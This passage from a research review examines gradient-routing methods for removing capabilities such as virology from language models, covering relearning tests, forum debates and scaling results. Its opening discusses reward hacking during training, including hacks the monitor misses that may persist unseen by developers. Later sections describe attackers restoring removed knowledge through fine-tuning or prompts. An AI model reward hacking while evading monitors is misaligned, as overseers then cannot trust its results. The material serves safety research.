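GRAFT often does worse on the intended task than a simple penalty. Since unflagged attempts update both adapters, some useful skill can end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed. The problem is harder if the model comes to hack on every attempt, because it then produces no honest solutions to learn from. This happened in a variant of a sorting task where the model did not distinguish prompts that allowed hacking from prompts that didn't. A penalty did slightly better there because it changed what the model tried.

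The anchor environment can also be essential. In six toy environments with a 135-million-parameter model, removing the anchor training reduced task performance to almost zero in two environments and below the starting model's level in another. Removing it made no significant difference in the arithmetic puzzles. Inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training and removes it afterwards, did as well as GRAFT when only half the puzzle prompts allowed hacking.

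Ward and colleagues give three possible reasons why GRAFT suppresses hacks that the monitor misses:

- **Pre-empted exploration.** A model that already earns its reward through detected hacks gains less from trying others.
- **Inoculation.** The forget adapter already makes the undetected hacks likely, so training on them changes the retain adapter less.
- **Absorption.** A smaller share of each update goes to the retain adapter.

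Pre-empted exploration explains the 8B result. The undetected kinds of hack never became common during training, so the retain adapter had little chance to learn them. The toy environments are a better test of the other two mechanisms, because in some of them the model kept using undetected hacks throughout training, and deletion still removed them.

This definition of absorption is narrower than the one from 2024. In the two-weight example, w_r learns little because w_f has already removed most of the error. Ward and colleagues would call this inoculation. The two weights split the remaining error equally, so the example contains no absorption by their definition.

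They describe their evidence for absorption as weak. In exploratory toy experiments, gradient sizes did not differ strongly between the adapters, whereas they had in SGTM. GRAFT outperformed a method that trains the forget adapter first and then freezes it, which suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter is not the whole explanation. But even equal sharing could give GRAFT an advantage. If w_f were frozen at 0.9, w_r would have to learn the remaining 0.1, instead of the 0.05 it would learn under equal sharing.

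Inoculation and absorption both work only if what the forget adapter learns from detected hacks also applies to undetected ones. How far this learning carries over varies. On a different coding task with a similar format, the 8B model hacked on 40% of attempts before the forget adapter was deleted, compared with 12% for the starting model. But in four of five variants with prompts less like those used in training, the hack rate stayed within about 2 percentage points of the starting model's. If the learning does not carry over, GRAFT can leave the undetected hacks in place, and a developer who relies on the same monitor will not see them.

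## Whether capabilities are really removed, and whether this holds in large models

A high loss on forget data does not prove that a model has lost an ability. The ability may only be suppressed, with the model still holding the knowledge but failing to use it. The deletion may also have damaged the model so badly that it predicts all text poorly.

To test whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed, researchers fine-tune the altered model on some forget data and measure how quickly, or how far, the loss falls. Suppressed knowledge should come back faster than removed knowledge, because training only has to undo whatever blocks it, not teach it again. But a damaged model also relearns slowly, so slow relearning is weak evidence of removal without a check on retain data.

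Cloud wrote on LessWrong that the smallest change that makes a model fail at a task may differ greatly from the smallest change that stops it relearning the task. He considered this a fundamental difficulty for post hoc unlearning. To illustrate, suppose a model computes its answer from thousands of weights and then multiplies the result by a gain of 1. Setting the gain to 0 ruins every answer, but retraining only has to restore one number. Zeroing the thousands of weights instead would also ruin every answer, but retraining would have to restore far more.

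Cloud and colleagues ran a retraining test in the children's-story experiment, using 64 forget stories. When every forget story was labelled, RMU at first gave the highest forget loss of any method, but retraining undid most of the effect. Data filtering was the most robust to retraining. ERA's forget loss after retraining was higher than RMU's, but ERA had also made the model worse in general, and after a correction for this the two methods performed about the same. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that ERA removes knowledge more robustly than post hoc unlearning when labels are complete. ERA had an advantage only when labels were missing. Applying RMU to an ERA model worked better than either method alone.

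### The virology experiment

The 0.7-billion-parameter virology model was the largest that the team trained in 2024. After routing 20 tokens to a small group of neurons and deleting those neurons, they measured the loss on virology papers and on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The changes from the original loss, in nats, were:

| Text | After deletion | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
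| Virology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Virology, without the 20 routed tokens | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| General text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

Deletion alone harmed the model's performance on general text more than on virology, so all the evidence that it removed virology in particular comes from the retraining. The team first trained the model for 32 steps on general text to make it coherent again, then trained it for 20 steps on two virology documents and recorded the lowest virology loss. A rise in loss of 0.182 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 17%, and a rise of 0.032 lowers it by about 3%.

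A LessWrong reader pointed out that the general text consisted of 32 different examples, while the virology text consisted of the same two examples repeated ten times. A model learns much less from repeated examples, so it might have stayed worse at virology only because the attempt to restore that ability was weaker.

The researchers accepted the criticism. They said they had thought of the first stage as a repair, and that it had lowered the loss on both general and virology text. They then retrained the model on its original mix of training data, which includes some of the virology papers, and repeated this 12 times with different samples. The loss on general text returned almost to its original level, while the loss on virology stayed about 0.1 nats above it.

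The fairer test cut the virology effect nearly in half. Even this test is mild, since an attacker would train mainly on virology rather than on a general mix. The researchers said they had updated the paper, but its public listing shows no version later than 29 November 2024, a week before the forum post that prompted the exchange, and the published table still gives the original 0.182.

Jack Sanderson, a LessWrong user, objected to the claim that *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*. Based on that table, he wrote that routing with partial labels looked much worse than filtering at resisting relearning. He expected complete labels to close the gap, but thought filtering would then probably have better general performance. The virology table cannot settle the comparison because it includes no filtered model. Sanderson still saw a use for routing, since partial labels are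 much easier to obtain than a thoroughly filtered training set.

### The dispute over baselines

The reader shash42 asked whether simpler methods could have matched ERA's results. One was to use only ERA's last step, fine-tuning on retain data, which might make a model forget everything else. Another was to combine that fine-tuning with gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on forget data. shash42 also suggested SSD and its successor Potion, which search an existing network for the relevant parts and had done well when only some of the bad data was labelled. If they worked here, there would be less reason to build a separate region during training.

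Cloud answered the first suggestion by citing a control in the paper's appendix C. The team had run ERA without the routing, and fine-tuning on retain data then had a negligible effect. He saw little value in testing more methods like gradient ascent, because they do not aim at robust removal and the team had already included RMU to represent them. The methods for partial labels were new to him, and he thought a comparison would be interesting, but he doubted that methods suited to correcting small flaws in training data could remove something as broad as virology.

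shash42 accepted the control but disputed the choice of stand-in. RMU adds noise to the model's internal representations, which seemed easier to reverse than methods that maximise the loss, such as TAR. RMU's quick recovery would then say little about the stronger methods.

Cloud replied that he suspected abilities strongly reinforced by training would be "too deeply ingrained" for post hoc methods to remove robustly without harming general performance. Routing might avoid this problem by separating the abilities as they form. He agreed that there was not yet enough evidence and that more extensive comparisons would be valuable.

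The team's failed attempts to apply ERA during fine-tuning fit this suspicion. Cloud was not surprised, because it seemed to him too late to move a concept once a model had settled on a way of representing it, though he acknowledged that he might lack imagination. The failure is stronger evidence about ERA than about post hoc methods in general. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2025 method, Redirection for Erasing Memory, that moves unwanted knowledge into added neurons after training and outperforms filtering when labels contain errors. It targets corrupted data, though, so it does not resolve Cloud's doubt about broad abilities.

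### Relearning tests after 2024

The SGTM paper has a much heavier relearning test. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of the Wikipedia models from which they had removed biology, using equal parts biology and other text, with 260,000 tokens of biology per step. They counted the steps until each model's biology loss fell to that of an ordinary model trained on everything.

Restoring biology to the RMU model took only 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens. The model trained with the weak filter, which removed only biology articles, needed 325 steps. The SGTM model and the model trained with the strict filter, which also removed the related sciences, each needed 350 steps, or about 92 million tokens. The original training data contained roughly 137 million biology tokens, so restoring the subject took about two-thirds of that amount for SGTM and about a tenth for RMU.

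Part of SGTM's result could come from general damage, since its loss on general knowledge was higher than that of either filtered model. In appendix E, the researchers tested this by stopping the training of filtered models early, when their retain loss equalled SGTM's, and fine-tuning them in the same way. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the SGTM model's relearning curve converged with that of the early-stopped weak-filter model. SGTM's small lead of 25 steps over the weak filter is therefore poor evidence of deeper removal.

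Model damage is a much weaker explanation for SGTM's lead over RMU. The fully trained weak-filter model had better general knowledge than the ordinary model, yet it took more than six times as many steps as RMU to relearn biology. A model can therefore relearn slowly without being damaged, and SGTM relearned about as slowly as a model that had never seen the biology articles. This supports Cloud's suspicion in the case of RMU, the stand-in that shash42 had questioned, but the test did not include TAR.

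Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with another post hoc method, MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible on forget data. In the story experiment, they fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 passages from each removed topic. The compute ratios below show performance relative to an ordinary model, so lower is better in the two columns for removed topics:

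| Method | General stories | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Performance on the topics recovered almost completely after MaxEnt, so MaxEnt had mostly suppressed them rather than removed them. GRAM stayed close to filtering both before and after relearning. DEMix had by far the lowest ratio after relearning, but only because it was bad at every kind of story. LoRA's lead over filtering may have a similar cause, since its general ratio was also lower.

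Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics absent from their training data. Children's stories share so much vocabulary and structure that a model trained on some topics can predict stories about others fairly well. Removing a module therefore cannot be expected to remove abilities the model also learns from the other stories.

The pattern was the same at 800 million parameters. Relearning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect, while GRAM, LoRA and filtering held up well. The attacker had 512 passages from each removed subject (about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of the training text on that subject) and could repeat them up to 200 times. The GRAM paper describes this as a limited adversary and predicts that substantially more data or compute would partly restore the ability even in filtered models. The SGTM test used over 170 times as many tokens before its model fully recovered, so GRAM's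 resistance to an attack of that kind is unknown.

GRAM's resistance also depends on the developer deleting the module. Roland and colleagues found that gradually turning a module's output back up restores performance on its subject to the ordinary model's level and leaves general performance unchanged. This is convenient for a company that serves several versions of a model from its own computers. But anyone who obtained all the weights could do the same, so a developer who publishes a model's weights would have to delete the sensitive modules first.

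Relearning is an imperfect measure of what a model knows. In their 2025 agenda, Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler noted that fine-tuning on even a little data might teach a model something new instead of revealing what was already there, in which case the test would overstate how much of the capability had survived. Comparing the model with one trained on filtered data helps, because both can learn from the same fine-tuning data.

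### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

An attacker may not need to retrain the model, because language models can use information in their prompt. A user could paste in the missing virology. Shilov and colleagues note that other researchers have shown filtered models to be vulnerable to this, and they expect SGTM to be vulnerable too. They propose SGTM as one of several layers of defence.

After Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues posted their results on LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models could learn continually and work out missing knowledge. The respondent pointed out that the question also applies to filtering. They argued that both methods would still help because a model might need millions of tokens of virology in its prompt, which would take computing power, and a company running the model could notice this material before the model produced dangerous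 instructions.

That defence is reasonable for models that users reach through a company's servers. It does not help once an attacker runs a downloaded copy, because nobody monitors the prompts. It also weakens as models get better at reasoning from a few documents, because the attacker has to supply less.

### From 28 million to 5 billion parameters

Sanderson also complained that the tests used a very small transformer. The 2024 story model had 28 million parameters, and later pretraining tests used models with up to 254 million parameters for SGTM and 5 billion for GRAM. GRAFT's runs at 8 and 32 billion parameters added adapters to already pretrained models, so they do not show whether routing works when pretraining a model that size.

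Cloud told 4gate that a convincing test might need a larger model, more data and a smaller share of forget data. GRAM's scaling experiment meets all three conditions better than the earlier work. Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the general training data from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens. Each sensitive subject made up about 0.25% of the text, a much smaller share than the forget data in the story and Wikipedia experiments.

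They compared GRAM with an ordinary model, LoRA adapters and a filtered model at each size, always keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. General performance stayed close to the ordinary model's at every size, while the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as the models grew. GRAM's results were close to the filtered model's. The researchers suggest that small models gain mainly from learning general features of language, which they can learn from any text, and that larger models gain more from subject-specific knowledge, so they fall further behind an ordinary model when text on a subject is missing.

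This trend is measured relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues say in their summary that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The absolute level matters more for misuse, because an attacker cares about what the model can do, not how it compares with an unrestricted one. The experiment shows that GRAM keeps pace with filtering as models grow, but it doesn't show that a large model without its virology module would be safe.

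Resistance to relearning also improved with model size, but the attacker had the same half a million tokens at every size. That is about 22% of the training text on each subject at 50 million parameters and about 0.2% at 5 billion. The researchers acknowledge that this shrinking share explains why relearning had less effect on larger models. A fixed amount of data is a fair model of an attacker who can find only a few documents, but it is less realistic for one with access to a scientific library, who could use more text against a larger model.

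The evidence is weakest for the largest models. Those with 2 and 5 billion parameters had only one run each, while the smaller models had three. At 5 billion, GRAM performed unexpectedly well on virology, the subject it was meant to keep. The authors attribute this to their settings interacting with model size, and they mark their guess at the correct value on the graph. They believe better settings would bring the result into line with filtering. An unexplained gain is less worrying than a failure to remove a capability, but it shows that the sensitivity to settings noted in 2024 remains.

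### What separates these tests from frontier models

Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept, because their models were orders of magnitude smaller than frontier systems. They removed Spanish and ordinary biology as substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Their models were too small to get meaningful scores on WMDP, a benchmark of questions about hazardous knowledge, so they relied on prediction loss. They checked that the rise in biology loss was spread over many tokens instead of coming from a few with extreme losses. This makes shallow suppression less likely, but it does not show that the model would fail at a dangerous task.

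GRAM used real papers on virology, nuclear physics and cybersecurity, subjects closer to the intended use. But its results are also measured as losses. Roland and colleagues say losses predict performance on later tasks well but may not give a complete picture.

Neither paper tests mixture-of-experts models. A developer using one would have to combine its learned routing of tokens with the imposed routing of gradients, and the results for ordinary transformers do not show how well the two would work together.

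After pretraining, developers also train commercial models to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Roland and colleagues say this later training could strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. The relearning tests do not settle which, because they measure the effect of training on the removed subject, not of months of training on everything else.

None of the gradient-routing papers that Cloud co-authored reports using the method in a released model. According to the July 2026 GRAM post, Anthropic had not applied the method to production models. That statement does not cover other developers or anything Anthropic has done since.
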